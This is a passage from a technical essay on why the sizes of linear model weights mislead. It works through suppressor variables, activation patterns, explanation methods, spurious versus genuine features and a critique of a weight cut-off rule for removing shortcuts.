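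The suppressor's entry is zero in both examples.

Haufe and colleagues prove that any linear model has exactly one such pattern if we write each feature as its pattern entry times the output, plus noise uncorrelated with the output. But the pattern describes the model's output, so it is a good guide to the signal only if the model recovers the signal well. For example, if s and d both have a variance of 1, fitting the heartbeat model with an L2 penalty of 0.1 changes the weights to 0.84 and −0.76. The noise no longer cancels completely, and the pattern becomes (1.29, 0.11). Haufe and colleagues suggest using the model's accuracy to judge whether its pattern is worth interpreting.

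For ordinary least squares, the pattern is proportional to each feature's covariance with the label, which you can calculate without fitting a model. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that in this case the pattern adds nothing to an analysis of one feature at a time. Patterns are more useful when the label is unavailable, or when the question is about a particular model's output.

They tested the method on 100 simulated datasets, each with 1,000 examples and 64 channels in an 8×8 grid. The signal was in the upper left and lower left corners. A much stronger distractor was in the upper left and upper right corners. They fitted logistic regressions and measured how well various maps of the grid correlated with the true map of the signal:

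| Map | Correlation with the true map |
|---|---|
| Weights, no penalty | 0.44 |
| Weights, L1 penalty | 0.65 |
| Weights, L2 penalty | 0.76 |
| Each channel's correlation with the label | 0.87 |
| Each channel's covariance with the label | 0.96–0.99 |
| Patterns | 0.96–0.99 |

The penalties brought the weights closer to the true map, but all three sets were still large in the upper right corner, where there was no signal. These weights were also very stable across datasets. Refitting on new samples can expose weights that are unstable because of collinearity, but it would make a suppressor look more convincing.

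### How explanation methods treat suppressors

Many methods are meant to explain a model by scoring the importance of its features. Wilming and colleagues tested more than a dozen of them on similar simulated images, using 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths. They counted a pixel as important only if it was statistically dependent on the label, and calculated each method's AUC for distinguishing important pixels from unimportant ones.

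At the strongest signal, the logistic regressions classified the images almost perfectly, and patterns had an AUC close to 1. Three other methods levelled off at around 0.6, where 0.5 is chance. One was LIME, which fits a simple linear model to a complex model's outputs around a single input. The other two, including Fisher, Rudin and Dominici's model reliance, scramble a feature and measure how much worse the predictions get. Both gave the corner with only the distractor much more importance than the corner with only the signal.

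The 2023 paper shows why algebraically for one informative feature and one suppressor. Scrambling the suppressor disrupts the subtraction, so the error rises. LIME approximately reproduces the model's weights, including the suppressor's. A counterfactual explanation, the smallest change to the input that would reverse the decision, also changes the suppressor. The methods that gave the suppressor a score of exactly zero, such as patterns, all used the correlations in the training data.

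However, using the correlations isn't enough. For a suppressor, the credit-sharing method in Chen and colleagues' study halves the credit that comes directly from the weight and adds a term that depends on the informative feature, so the total is generally not zero.

Wilming and colleagues concede that real suppressors are probably at least slightly correlated with the label. It is unclear how much importance the correct answer should give such a suppressor.

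### Removing the correlations first

Since suppressors depend on correlations between features, removing those correlations before training seems natural. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues, 2026) tests five transformations for this purpose. Four are forms of whitening, which Holstege and colleagues used against shortcuts. The fifth, partial regression, replaces each feature with what remains after predicting it from all the others.

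On the problem with one informative feature and one suppressor, only partial regression reduced the suppressor's weight to zero. In the two-class example, partial regression replaces x₁ with x₁ − 0.8x₂, which equals u and contains all the evidence about the class, so the transformed x₂ adds nothing. But the model still uses the original x₂ as much as before, because the subtraction is now part of the first feature instead of the weights.

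With Cholesky whitening, one of the four forms of whitening, the suppressor's weight depends on the order of the columns. This method leaves the first feature's direction unchanged and removes its correlation with the second. Clark and colleagues put the informative feature first, and the suppressor kept a weight. If they had put the suppressor first, the second feature would have been proportional to u and the suppressor's weight would have been zero.

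The success of partial regression carries over to more features for a least-squares model with exact covariances, although Clark and colleagues say it won't. The weight on each transformed feature is the original feature's covariance with the label, divided by the variance of the part of that feature that the other features can't predict. A suppressor's covariance with the label is zero, so its weight is zero too. But the variance in the denominator is tiny for a feature with near-copies, so small errors in estimating the covariances can produce large weights.

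This may help explain why partial regression did poorly on images. Clark and colleagues used four tasks, one linear and three non-linear, each with 10,000 images of 8×8 pixels. Each task was to tell apart images with T-shaped and L-shaped blocks. Smoothing the background noise made neighbouring pixels strongly correlated. They trained three kinds of model and applied 16 explanation methods, checking whether the most important pixels were inside the shapes.

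Sphering, symmetric orthogonalisation and optimal signal preservation worked best here, although all three had failed on the two-feature problem. Each method keeps every new feature matched to an original one. They raised average performance nearly to the level for uncorrelated backgrounds, while partial regression and Cholesky whitening did worse. The gains varied between explanation methods, and Clark and colleagues conclude that whitening does not fundamentally protect against suppressors.

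### Patterns for non-linear models

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends patterns to models in which a feature's effect depends on the other features. Its method, PatternLocal, first approximates the model around one input with a linear model, for example by using LIME. It then calculates each feature's covariance with the linear model's output over training examples near that input, giving closer examples more influence.

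Their toy example has two signals, s₁ and s₂, and noise d. The features are

x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d, x₃ = d,

and the label is positive if s₁ and s₂ have the same sign. The best classifier uses the sign of (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), because this product equals s₁s₂. Its slopes with respect to the three features are s₂, s₁ and s₁ − s₂. If s₁ = 2 and s₂ = −1, the local weights are therefore in the ratio −1 : 2 : 3, and the suppressor x₃ has the largest. But if d has a variance of V, the covariance of x₃ with the local output is proportional to

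(−1 × V) + (2 × −V) + (3 × V) = 0.

In a simulation with 2,500 examples, LIME and two similar methods gave x₃ substantial importance, and PatternLocal gave it almost none.

This calculation uses covariances from the whole dataset. In a very small, round neighbourhood, the features would be nearly uncorrelated and the pattern would reproduce the local weights. The neighbourhood must therefore be wide enough to include the correlation that makes x₃ a suppressor, but narrow enough for the linear approximation to hold.

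Gjølbye and colleagues also tested PatternLocal on 40,000 larger images of block shapes per dataset, using neural networks with at least 90% accuracy. It clearly beat the other explanation methods on the two non-linear tasks. In one of these tasks, the shapes moved and rotated over correlated noise, and two simple edge detectors that don't use the model did as well as PatternLocal or better. On brain scans with artificial lesions, where the edges were less clear, the edge detectors failed in the examples shown. PatternLocal's maps matched these lesions better than LIME's did.

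They tuned every method's settings to match the true maps on separate validation images. Someone explaining a real model has no true map to tune against, so PatternLocal may work less well in practice.

### Is weight on a suppressor a mistake?

Wilming and colleagues call it a false positive when a suppressor is given importance, because people usually assume that a highlighted feature is related to the outcome. If the model predicts a disease, people may treat the feature as a risk factor or even a cause.

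Someone responsible for the model could reply that the model really does use the suppressor, and that its predictions depend on the noise staying the same. In the two-class example, suppose somebody trains the model while the correlation between x₁ and x₂ is 0.8, but the correlation later changes:

| Correlation in use | Accuracy with both features | Accuracy with x₁ alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 79.8% | 69.1% |
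| 0.4 | 69.1% | 69.1% |
| 0 | 65.2% | 69.1% |
| −0.8 | 61.5% | 69.1% |

If the correlation fell below 0.4, the model would do better without x₂. In the brain recording, this could happen if the second electrode came loose. A reader could anticipate this problem from the weight of −2.22, but not from the pattern entry of zero.

Wilming and colleagues ask whether a feature is associated with the label, and for x₂ that association is zero. The person responsible for the model wants to know how much the model relies on x₂. Its log-odds fall by 2.22 whenever x₂ rises by one unit and x₁ stays the same. Wilming and colleagues define the features that influence the model separately from those that depend on the label, and their benchmark tests only whether methods find those that depend on the label. A low score for Fisher and colleagues' model reliance therefore doesn't mean that it measures reliance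 badly.

A feature can also have a large pattern entry when the model doesn't use it. The photo caption that mentions water had a weight of zero, but its pattern entry would be large because it correlates with the output. Patterns therefore don't reliably measure how much a model relies on a feature, just as weights don't reliably measure association.

### When single features are not enough

Checking each feature's association with the label separately avoids suppressors, but it can miss features that matter only in combination. Suppose two features are independent coin flips, each −1 or +1, and the label is their product. Neither feature reveals anything about the label by itself, but together they determine it. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, use an example like this to argue that a measure of importance has to consider features together. (They print it with values of 0 and 1,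 for which each feature does have an association of its own.)

The usual way to consider features together is to compare people who have the same values of the others, which lets suppressors back in. Martin and Haufe show this with a patient who eats breakfast before a diabetes test. Blood glucose G depends on the grams of carbohydrate eaten, C, and on whether the patient has diabetes, Y:

G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + noise.

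The noise has a standard deviation of 10, and 15% of patients have diabetes, whatever they ate. By the same calculation as for the two overlapping classes,

log-odds of diabetes = 0.40G − 0.16C − 43.7.

C has a standard deviation of 25, so its per-SD weight is −4.0, compared with about 8.0 for glucose. The weight is negative because a large breakfast can also explain a high glucose reading, but someone could misread it as evidence that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

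Martin and Haufe's remedy is to ask what a feature reveals about the label when somebody *sets* the other features, instead of merely observing them. For a feature Xⱼ and a set S of other features, they measure

E[Y | Xⱼ, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)],

where do(S) means setting the features in S to chosen values. They then take a weighted average over all the possible sets S. If somebody could set a patient's glucose to 120, the reading would no longer depend on breakfast or diabetes, so learning about breakfast would reveal nothing about diabetes. Breakfast therefore gets zero importance. Its usefulness in interpreting the glucose reading counts towards the importance of glucose.

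The method can also correct a wrong sign. In another simulated example, a higher body mass index raises the risk of diabetes, but ordinary Shapley values, which average over observed values of the other features, make it look protective. Martin and Haufe's version gives it the expected positive effect.

The method requires knowing which features cause which, or estimating this from the data under strong assumptions. It also requires new models for every set S, and the number of sets doubles with each extra feature. Martin and Haufe tested the method on problems with at most eight features.

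Even with the right causal diagram, an importance of zero for breakfast only describes the link between breakfast and diabetes. The model can still rely on the breakfast record. Suppose a patient without diabetes eats 60 grams of carbohydrate and has a typical reading of 109. The model gives this patient a 0.006% chance of diabetes. If a nurse records the breakfast as zero, the estimate rises to 47%.

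## Can the size of a weight separate spurious from genuine features?

Suppose a linear model has no suppressors, near-copies or penalty, and all its features have the same units and spread. The sizes of its weights then rank the features by how strongly each one predicts the label when the others stay fixed. They still can't separate spurious features from genuine ones because, as in the two-cue model, the same data can arise when a different feature is spurious.

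### Two explanations for the same data

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, give an example with pictures of the handwritten digits 0 and 1, coloured red or green. Half the pictures come from one setting and half from another, but nobody recorded which. The data could have arisen from either of two tasks:

- In the shape task, the label depends on the digit's shape and matches it 75% of the time in both settings. The colour follows the label, 80% of the time in setting 1 and 90% in setting 2.
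- In the colour task, the label depends on the colour and matches it 85% of the time in both settings. The shape follows the label, 80% of the time in setting 1 and 70% in setting 2.

In both tasks, shape matches the label in 75% of the pictures and colour in 85%, and their errors are independent. Each combination of shape, colour and label is therefore as common in one task as in the other. With the features coded as −1 and +1, a logistic regression learns a weight of ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10 for shape and ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73 for colour.

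A rule that flags the feature with the largest weight is right in the shape task and wrong in the colour task, and a rule that flags the smallest weight does the reverse. Any rule that uses only the weights has the same input in both tasks, so it gives the same answer and must be wrong in at least one. Collecting more pictures or using the whole dataset instead of the weights doesn't help.

Lin and colleagues trained classifiers on both tasks and tested them on new pictures in which the spurious feature matched the label only 10% of the time. Classifiers trained in the ordinary way were 14.5% accurate in the shape task and 80.1% accurate in the colour task. A classifier that always followed colour would have scored 10% and 85%, so the ordinary classifiers evidently relied mostly on colour in both tasks.

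They also prove a general version. Whenever the spurious features are related to the label, some other process would produce the same data with a different set of stable features. This other process need not be plausible. For film reviews, it might be one in which directors' names determine the sentiment. People would rule that out, but they would do so using what they know about reviews, which isn't in the weights.

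### What could break the tie

If somebody had recorded where each picture came from, we could fit a separate model for each setting:

| Task | Feature | Weight, all pictures | Weight, setting 1 | Weight, setting 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | Shape (genuine) | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Shape | Colour (spurious) | 1.73 | 1.39 | 2.20 |
| Colour | Shape (spurious) | 1.10 | 1.39 | 0.85 |
| Colour | Colour (genuine) | 1.73 | 1.73 | 1.73 |

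The spurious feature is the one whose weight changes between settings, whether its weight is the larger or the smaller of the two. Lin and colleagues confirmed that the settings contain enough information to tell the features apart. A method that was given the settings and searched for a classifier optimal in both reached 66.4% in the shape task and 84.7% in the colour task. Models given only the genuine feature reached 72.1% and 85.0%.

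A second setting helps only if the shortcut behaves differently there. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, prove this for a linear model in which the spurious features follow the label, as colour does in the shape task. If they follow it identically in every setting, no amount of data is enough to identify the genuine features. If the settings differ, the number of examples required is proportional to 1/γ², where γ measures the size of the difference, so halving the difference quadruples the data required. This result also assumes that the differences between settings expose every spurious direction. Two hospitals that both put a metal token in the same corner of their X-rays would therefore be a poor test of a model that relies on the token.

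A changing weight doesn't prove that a feature is spurious either. Mood's work on missing predictors implies that a genuine feature's weight will shrink in a setting where some unmeasured factor has more influence on the label.

An assumption about what shortcuts look like could also break the tie. Lin and colleagues tested one such method, EIIL, which isn't given the settings. It first trains an ordinary model, then uses that model to guess which pictures belong together, on the assumption that the model relies on the spurious feature. EIIL reached 67.2% in the shape task, slightly better than the method that was given the settings, but only 17.8% in the colour task. The assumption was true only in the shape task, and nothing in the pictures could have revealed this.

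A more direct test is to intervene, for example by recolouring a picture and asking whether the correct label has changed. For text, this usually means replacing a word and asking a person to judge the result. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes a common shortcut in which researchers alter a property they believe is irrelevant to the label and check whether the model's prediction changes. This tests whether the model relies on the property, but not whether the property is irrelevant.

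### What annotators made of the largest weights

Wang and Culotta relied on human judgement, and used a cut-off on weights only to choose which words to judge. They trained logistic regressions with words as features on four datasets of single sentences or tweets. Film reviews and Kindle book reviews were labelled positive or negative, and Wikipedia comments and tweets were labelled toxic or non-toxic. The researchers kept words whose weights had a magnitude of at least 1.0, but lowered the cut-off to 0.7 for tweets to get a similar number of words.

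In the film reviews, "enjoyable", "masterpiece" and "spielberg" had large positive weights, and "boring", "failure" and "seagal" had large negative ones. (Steven Seagal is an actor known mostly for martial-arts films.) The weight on "seagal" was larger in magnitude than the weight on "failure".

Wang and Culotta wanted to know whether replacing a word would change the label. Since they couldn't run that experiment for hundreds of words, they looked for pairs of similar sentences already in the data. For each sentence containing a word, they took up to five words on either side and used the language model BERT to find the most similar context in a sentence without that word. The word's estimated effect is

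average of (label of the sentence − label of its closest match),

where labels are +1 or −1. For example, they matched a positive sentence about how "refreshing" it is to see a certain kind of film with a negative one about how "rare" it is, which contributes 1 − (−1) = 2. They matched a positive sentence about the direction of "spielberg" with a positive one about the direction of "kevin", which contributes zero.

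The estimated effects alone weren't enough, because many words had no close match. Some spurious and genuine words had similar estimated effects, but the genuine words tended to have closer matches. Wang and Culotta therefore trained a second logistic regression to predict whether a word is spurious. Its features include the estimated effect, the closeness of the matches and the word's weight in the original model. Two annotators labeled the words as spurious or genuine and agreed on 96% of them.

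| Dataset | Judged spurious | Judged genuine | Share spurious | AUC, same dataset | AUC, trained on the other dataset for the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 90 | 174 | 34% | 0.776 | 0.741 |
| Kindle reviews | 119 | 100 | 54% | 0.657 | 0.699 |
| Toxic comments | 40 | 73 | 35% | 0.823 | 0.726 |
| Toxic tweets | 72 | 45 | 62% | 0.686 | 0.744 |

The word classifier's AUCs of 0.66 to 0.82 are well above chance, but its predictions are a poor basis for deleting words without human review. Many of its mistakes involved genuine words too rare to have good matches.

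Altogether, the annotators judged 321 of 713 words spurious, or 45%. Deleting all 713 for their large weights would therefore have removed more genuine words than spurious ones. The share in the full lists could be quite different, because the 713 are a labelled subset of the 1,306 words above the cut-offs, and for toxicity the researchers considered only words that pointed towards the toxic label.

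Nobody labelled the words below the cut-offs, so the study can't show whether words with large weights are more likely to be spurious than words with small ones. They may well be less likely. Two thirds of the labelled words, which all had large weights, were genuine. The share is probably lower among words with small weights, because most words in a film review express no opinion.

Wang and Culotta then removed words from the models, starting with those the word classifier rated most likely to be spurious. They tested the models on a majority group of sentences, in which a spurious word points to the correct label, and a minority group, in which it points to the wrong one, as "spielberg" does in a negative review. Removing spurious words raised the AUC in the minority group by up to 0.20 for films and up to 0.30 for Kindle books, but lowered it by about 0.20 in the majority group for both.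 For toxicity, accuracy in the minority group rose by up to 20 percentage points for comments and up to 30 for tweets.

Performance on both groups of reviews combined gradually fell because the majority group was larger. Someone checking each removal against ordinary test data would have concluded that deleting "spielberg" was a mistake.

The researchers also tried skipping the annotators by keeping only the words in a general dictionary of about 7,800 positive and negative words. This scored 0.05 to 0.2 lower than their method. The dictionary omitted "typo", which is a serious complaint about a Kindle book, and didn't distinguish between "joke" referring to a joke in a film and "joke" referring to the film itself.

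### Are shortcuts simpler than genuine features?

Large weights would be much better evidence of shortcuts if shortcuts were usually simple, linear features and genuine features were usually too complicated for a linear model to use. EIIL relies on a related assumption, as does the idea of simplicity bias that Holstege and colleagues invoked when they whitened activations.

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) studies a case in which the assumption holds perfectly. Every feature is −1 or +1, and the label is +1 if the features x₁ and x₂ differ and −1 if they are the same. A third feature, x₃, is a shortcut that disagrees with the label in a fraction ε of examples, and the rest are noise. Like the two coin flips whose product was the label, neither x₁ nor x₂ predicts the label on its own. A logistic regression therefore gives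 them weights of zero and gives x₃ a weight of ln((1 − ε)/ε), which is 2.20 if ε is 0.1, so a weight screen would flag only the shortcut.

LaBonte and Muthukumar study a neural network with one hidden layer, which can learn the genuine rule. They prove that it learns the shortcut first, and exponentially fast. Once the network classifies most examples confidently, little remains to drive further learning, and the genuine rule stays suppressed. If ε shrinks fast enough as the number of features grows, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut agrees with the label and 0% on the rest. This happens even with about as many examples as the network would need to learn the genuine rule if there were no shortcut. If ε stays fixed, they have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the genuine rule too, without forgetting the shortcut.

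In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) offer an explanation based on how common a pattern is. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) describes how a training step on one example changes a network's output on another. Its eigenfunctions split the output into components, and the error in each decays as exp(−ηκt), where η is the learning rate, t is the training time and κ is the component's eigenvalue. The network therefore learns the components with large eigenvalues first.

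In a linear network trained on data that form clusters, larger clusters produce larger eigenvalues. They also have more influence after training. If the averages of the clusters are at right angles to each other and training minimises squared error, the weight on the component for one cluster has a magnitude of

πm/(V + πm²),

where π is the cluster's share of the data, m is the distance of its average from zero, and V is the average variance within clusters. Suppose m is 1, a cluster of pictures with the shortcut makes up 45% of the data, and a cluster of pictures that contradict it makes up 5%. If V is 1, the weights are 0.31 and 0.05. If V is only 0.01, they are 0.98 and 0.83, so the common pattern has little advantage when the clusters are tight.

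This result is about frequency. Lim and colleagues assume that most examples contain the shortcut, but the formula would favour a genuine feature in the same way if that feature marked the largest clusters. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) likewise proves that networks learn a spurious feature faster early in training when it is frequent and stronger than the genuine one.

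Lim and colleagues also measured real networks on five image datasets, including Waterbirds and CelebA. The shortcuts were less predictive of the label than the genuine features but more *available*, meaning they lined up better with the components that training learns first. All five datasets have known shortcuts, and in four of them the shortcut was set to match the label in 95% of the training images. These datasets can show that networks are biased toward these particular shortcuts, but not that shortcuts in general are simple.

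The finding that shortcuts are less predictive counts against a weight screen. When a linear model can use both features, as in the model with two cues, logistic regression gives the larger weight to the more reliable one, which would be the genuine feature. Simplicity bias favours the screen mainly when a linear model can't use the genuine feature, as in LaBonte and Muthukumar's example.

Many genuine features are easy to use. Words such as "boring" and "refreshing" are as simple as "spielberg", and the annotators judged 174 of the 264 words from film reviews to be genuine. In Lin and colleagues' colour task, the easy feature is the right one. *FiLoRA* (2026) compared how well genuine and spurious features separate the labels in several datasets, and found only marginal differences by one of its measures. In some tests on film and emotional speech datasets, the spurious features did at least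 as well as the genuine ones.

It isn't clear what "simple" means. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) assumes in its analysis that genuine features are harder to learn than spurious ones, but acknowledges that easy and difficult features have no canonical definition.

Shortcuts can also be complicated. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) planted several kinds of shortcut in existing datasets and trained BERT on them. They then tested the model with the shortcut intact and again with the shortcut's relation to the label changed, usually reversed.

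| Planted shortcut | Task | Accuracy, shortcut intact | Accuracy, shortcut changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "honestly" | Emotions | 91.4% | 20.3% |
| A country or a city | Emotions | 91.5% | 33.7% |
| Formal or casual style | Emotions | 89.1% | 30.2% |
| Style of Shakespeare or Hemingway | Emotions | 73.7% | 18.7% |
| Opinion of a beer's aroma | Rating its feel in the mouth | 91.2% | 69.5% |

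"Honestly" is the only shortcut that a list of weights would show clearly, because it is a single word. The second shortcut was an added sentence naming the country or city where the author supposedly wrote the text. None of the places in the test data had appeared in training, so BERT must have learned the difference between countries and cities. A model with one weight per word would have no weights for the new names and would spread its reliance on the old ones across 210 names.

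A formal style is likewise spread over vocabulary and sentence structure. The beer shortcut is even harder to find, because its words look like genuine features. "Incredible" can help predict a rating, but the reviewer may be describing the smell when the task is to rate the feel, and we can't tell from the word's weight which of the two the reviewer was praising.

### Can any single word be genuine?

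Wang and Culotta's annotators assumed that some words are genuine features. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) reject this assumption for tasks meant to test whether a machine understands language. A competent reader knows that "amazing" can appear in a sarcastic or negated sentence, so the word alone shouldn't reveal the sentiment. Gardner and colleagues define a competency problem as one in which every label is equally likely given any single feature, so only combinations of features carry information about the label. Any correlation between one word and the label is then an artefact of how people collected the data.

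In their model of how artefacts arise, the person writing the data starts from balanced examples, but discards each negative example containing "amazing" with probability r and draws again. Among the remaining examples that contain "amazing", the share with a positive label is 1/(2 − r). The odds of a positive label are therefore 1/(1 − r), and the log-odds are −ln(1 − r). If the word is rare and unrelated to the other words, the log-odds are roughly its weight in a logistic regression. Wang and Culotta's cut-off of 1.0 would correspond to discarding 63% of the negative examples that contain the word, so it would miss a milder bias.

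Gardner and colleagues therefore use a significance test instead of a cut-off. For two equally common labels, a word that occurs n times, with a share p̂ of those occurrences in positive examples, gets the score

z = (p̂ − 0.5)/√(0.25/n).

A word that appears 10,000 times, 55% of them in positive examples, has a z-score of 10. A word that appears 20 times, 19 of them in positive examples, has a z-score of 4.0. Correcting for a vocabulary of 28,000 words raises the threshold to about 5, so the test flags only the common word. A cut-off on weights would flag only the rare word, because its log-odds are 2.94, compared with 0.20 for the common word.

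Gardner and colleagues applied a three-label version to SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs for the same task as MultiNLI ("follows", "contradicts" or "neither"). The strongest artefacts for "neither" were "for" and "to". These slight correlations affected a language model trained on the data. Given a single word as input, the model assigned "follows" a probability 14.7 percentage points higher for the 50 words most strongly linked to that label than for the 50 most weakly linked. One-word inputs are very unnatural, as the researchers admit, so the effect could differ in whole sentences.

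Under this definition, a weight screen can't wrongly flag a word whose weight reflects a real correlation, but there are also no genuine words to separate from the spurious ones. Gardner and colleagues concede that using "amazing" helps if the aim is only to classify film reviews accurately. Their definition suits a test of understanding, but for someone who wants to sort reviews, it would label as spurious most of the features that make a linear classifier work.

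Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects to treating all such correlations alike. Suppose the reviewers like pizza, so "pizza" predicts positive restaurant reviews, as "amazing" does. It is easy to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza, but hard to imagine any who use "amazing" as an insult. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" usually leaves the sentiment unchanged, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. Eisenstein calls the label *invariant* to a feature if changing the feature never changes the label.

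Reviews generated from a small grammar show that a word can correlate with a label without affecting it, and vice versa. If 80% of the reviews of pizza are positive and 80% of the reviews of sushi are negative, "pizza" predicts the label although the label is invariant to it. Now suppose the grammar combines "is" or "isn't" with "delicious" or "disappointing", and all four combinations are equally common. Half the reviews with "isn't" are positive, and so are half of those with "delicious". A linear model would give both words a weight of zero, although changing either one always reverses the sentiment.

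Eisenstein concludes that a spurious feature must correlate with the label, but that identifying one also requires knowledge of the task. This knowledge can be partial. For example, we don't need a causal model of how people write film reviews to be confident that a review's sentiment shouldn't depend on who acted in the film.

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, divide the suspicious words further, using two probabilities:

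- The probability of *necessity* is the chance that the label would change if something else replaced the feature, among examples that have both the feature and the label.
- The probability of *sufficiency* is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label, among examples that have neither.

In film reviews, the word "Titanic" has necessity and sufficiency close to zero. The word "not" has high necessity in inference datasets, because it often appears when one sentence contradicts another, and removing it would usually end the contradiction. Its sufficiency is low, because adding "not" to a sentence often doesn't create a contradiction. Joshi and colleagues count a feature as spurious to the extent that it isn't sufficient, which they admit might make every feature of language spurious.

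Their distinction matters most for deciding what to do with a flagged word. "Titanic" and "not" could easily have weights of the same size, but deleting "Titanic" from a model doesn't harm its ability to classify sentiment, while deleting "not" leaves it unable to distinguish "not good" from "good". Joshi and colleagues found that removing necessary features from a network's internal representation significantly hurt its performance, which fits Holstege and colleagues' suspicion that a model of MultiNLI needs its negation words.

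Words that look genuine can still cause errors in new data. In *Discovering Highly Influential Shortcut Reasoning*, Haraguchi, Shirai and colleagues (2023) applied a sentiment classifier trained on tweets to Amazon reviews. They flagged a word if the model usually predicted the same label when the word was present, was mostly right on tweets containing it, and did worse on reviews containing it than on reviews in general. Nearly all the flagged patterns contained sentiment words. The model called 97.5% of reviews containing "worst" negative, and its F-score on those reviews was 25 points below its overall score. Many neutral reviews both praise and criticise a product, and the model apparently based its prediction on only one of the two.

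Wang and Culotta's annotators would presumably have called "worst" genuine, and it does express an opinion. Haraguchi and colleagues' test finds cases where a word isn't enough to determine the label. It doesn't establish that the word caused the errors, since reviews with mixed opinions may be hard to classify with or without it.

### Why a weight is not a causal effect

Eisenstein and Joshi et al. both ask what would happen to the label if somebody changed a feature. A weight of 1.73 doesn't measure this, because it comes from comparing different examples that happen to have different values of the feature, not from changing the feature in one example.

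In the shape task on Lin and colleagues' pictures, changing the shape raises the probability of the label from 25% to 75%. The log-odds rise by 2.20 over two units, or 1.10 per unit, which equals the weight on shape. Changing a picture's colour doesn't change its label, yet colour has a weight of 1.73. In the colour task, only the colour weight of 1.73 is a causal effect.

Epidemiologists have a name for reading a whole list of weights as causal effects. Westreich and Greenland (2013), in *The Table 2 Fallacy*, named it after the table in which medical papers often print the results of a regression. Their example is a study of whether HIV infection raises the risk of stroke. Age and smoking may affect both, so the researchers include them:

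log-odds of stroke = b + w₁ × HIV + w₂ × smoking + w₃ × age.

Suppose smoking can make HIV infection more likely, age can affect both smoking and HIV, and nothing relevant is missing from the model. Then w₁ is the total effect of HIV, but w₂ is only the part of smoking's effect that doesn't pass through HIV. If smoking caused strokes solely by making infection more likely, w₂ would be zero even though smoking causes strokes. Likewise, w₃ leaves out any effect age has through smoking or HIV.

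Now suppose an unmeasured factor makes people more likely both to smoke and to have a stroke. The weight on HIV is still correct, because the factor is connected to HIV only through smoking, which the model holds fixed. The weight on smoking is wrong because it includes some of the factor's effect. The weight on age is also wrong. Smoking depends on both age and the unmeasured factor, so among people who smoke the same amount, age and the factor are correlated, and the weight on age absorbs some of the factor's effect. Only the weight on HIV has a causal meaning, and we can't tell that from the sizes of the three weights.

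*Reflection on modern methods* concludes that estimating the effect of another variable generally requires another model. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a primer for stroke researchers, goes further and says the weights on the adjustment variables are not worth reporting. That would be bad advice for someone checking a classifier, because those weights still show what the classifier relies on. But a classifier's designers usually don't choose its features as controls for a single variable of interest, so there is little reason to expect any of its weights to be causal.

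Even a correct estimate of a feature's causal effect wouldn't show whether the feature is spurious. A cough doesn't cause pneumonia, but it is a genuine feature for diagnosing it. Conversely, the negative weight on asthma in the pneumonia data could be a fair estimate of asthma's total effect under the care that hospitals gave, but it would still be the wrong basis for deciding whom to send home.

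## What happens when every feature above a cut-off is removed?

A large weight doesn't show that a feature is spurious, but deleting the features with the largest weights might still do more good than harm. *Fairness is Not Flat* (Rodriguez-Alvarez, 2026) proposes fitting a logistic regression, automatically deleting every feature whose weight is more than twice the average size, and training the main neural network on the rest. The preprint, from April 2026, is short and uses only one real dataset, so it provides limited evidence for the rule, but it states the rule precisely enough for us to check each step.

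With k features, the rule deletes feature j if

|wⱼ| > 2(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₖ|)/k.

Rodriguez-Alvarez reasons that shortcuts are simple enough for a linear model to exploit, whereas genuine relationships need a more flexible model. The preprint's synthetic test satisfies this assumption by design. It adds a shortcut to an XOR problem, as LaBonte and Muthukumar's does, so the genuine features have weights of about zero and only the shortcut has a large weight. In Lin and colleagues' colour task, however, the genuine feature has the larger weight.

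### A cut-off relative to the average

The cut-off is twice the average weight, so the rule deletes a feature only if it has more than 2/k of the total weight, where k is the number of features. With two features, the rule can never delete either, because a feature would need more than the total weight. With three, a feature needs more than twice the weight of the other two combined. If the rule deletes m features, together they have more than 2m/k of the total, so m must be less than k/2. If most of the features in a dataset are shortcuts, the rule will therefore leave some of them in.

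Adding useless features lowers the average, which can push other features over the cut-off. Suppose we add features of pure noise to the model with cues A and B, whose weights are 1.39 and 2.20. With enough data, the noise features get weights of about zero:

| Noise features added | Cut-off | Features deleted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.58 | None |
| 1 | 2.39 | None |
| 2 | 1.79 | B |
| 3 | 1.43 | B |
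| 4 | 1.19 | A and B |

Before any deletion, the model makes the same predictions in every row. The number of features also depends on the data's encoding. For example, a native-country column with 41 possible values can become 41 yes-or-no features.

In a large model, the rule will nearly always delete something. If the weights follow a bell curve around zero, about 11% of them exceed twice the average size, even if every feature is noise. In the newsgroup classifier, that would be roughly 870 of the 7,831 words.

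Applying the rule again to the remaining features can remove more. For independent features with weights of 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, the first cut-off is 12.4, so the rule removes the first feature. If the other weights keep their proportions after retraining, a second application removes the second feature. Rodriguez-Alvarez applies the rule once and doesn't explain why once is enough.

### Capital gain in the Adult data

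The real dataset, Adult, has 48,842 records from a 1994 US survey and is used to predict whether a person's income exceeds $50,000. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) counts more than 300 papers on algorithmic fairness that use it. In Rodriguez-Alvarez's logistic regression, capital gain (the profit from selling assets such as shares) had a weight of 23.63, above the cut-off of 8.71.

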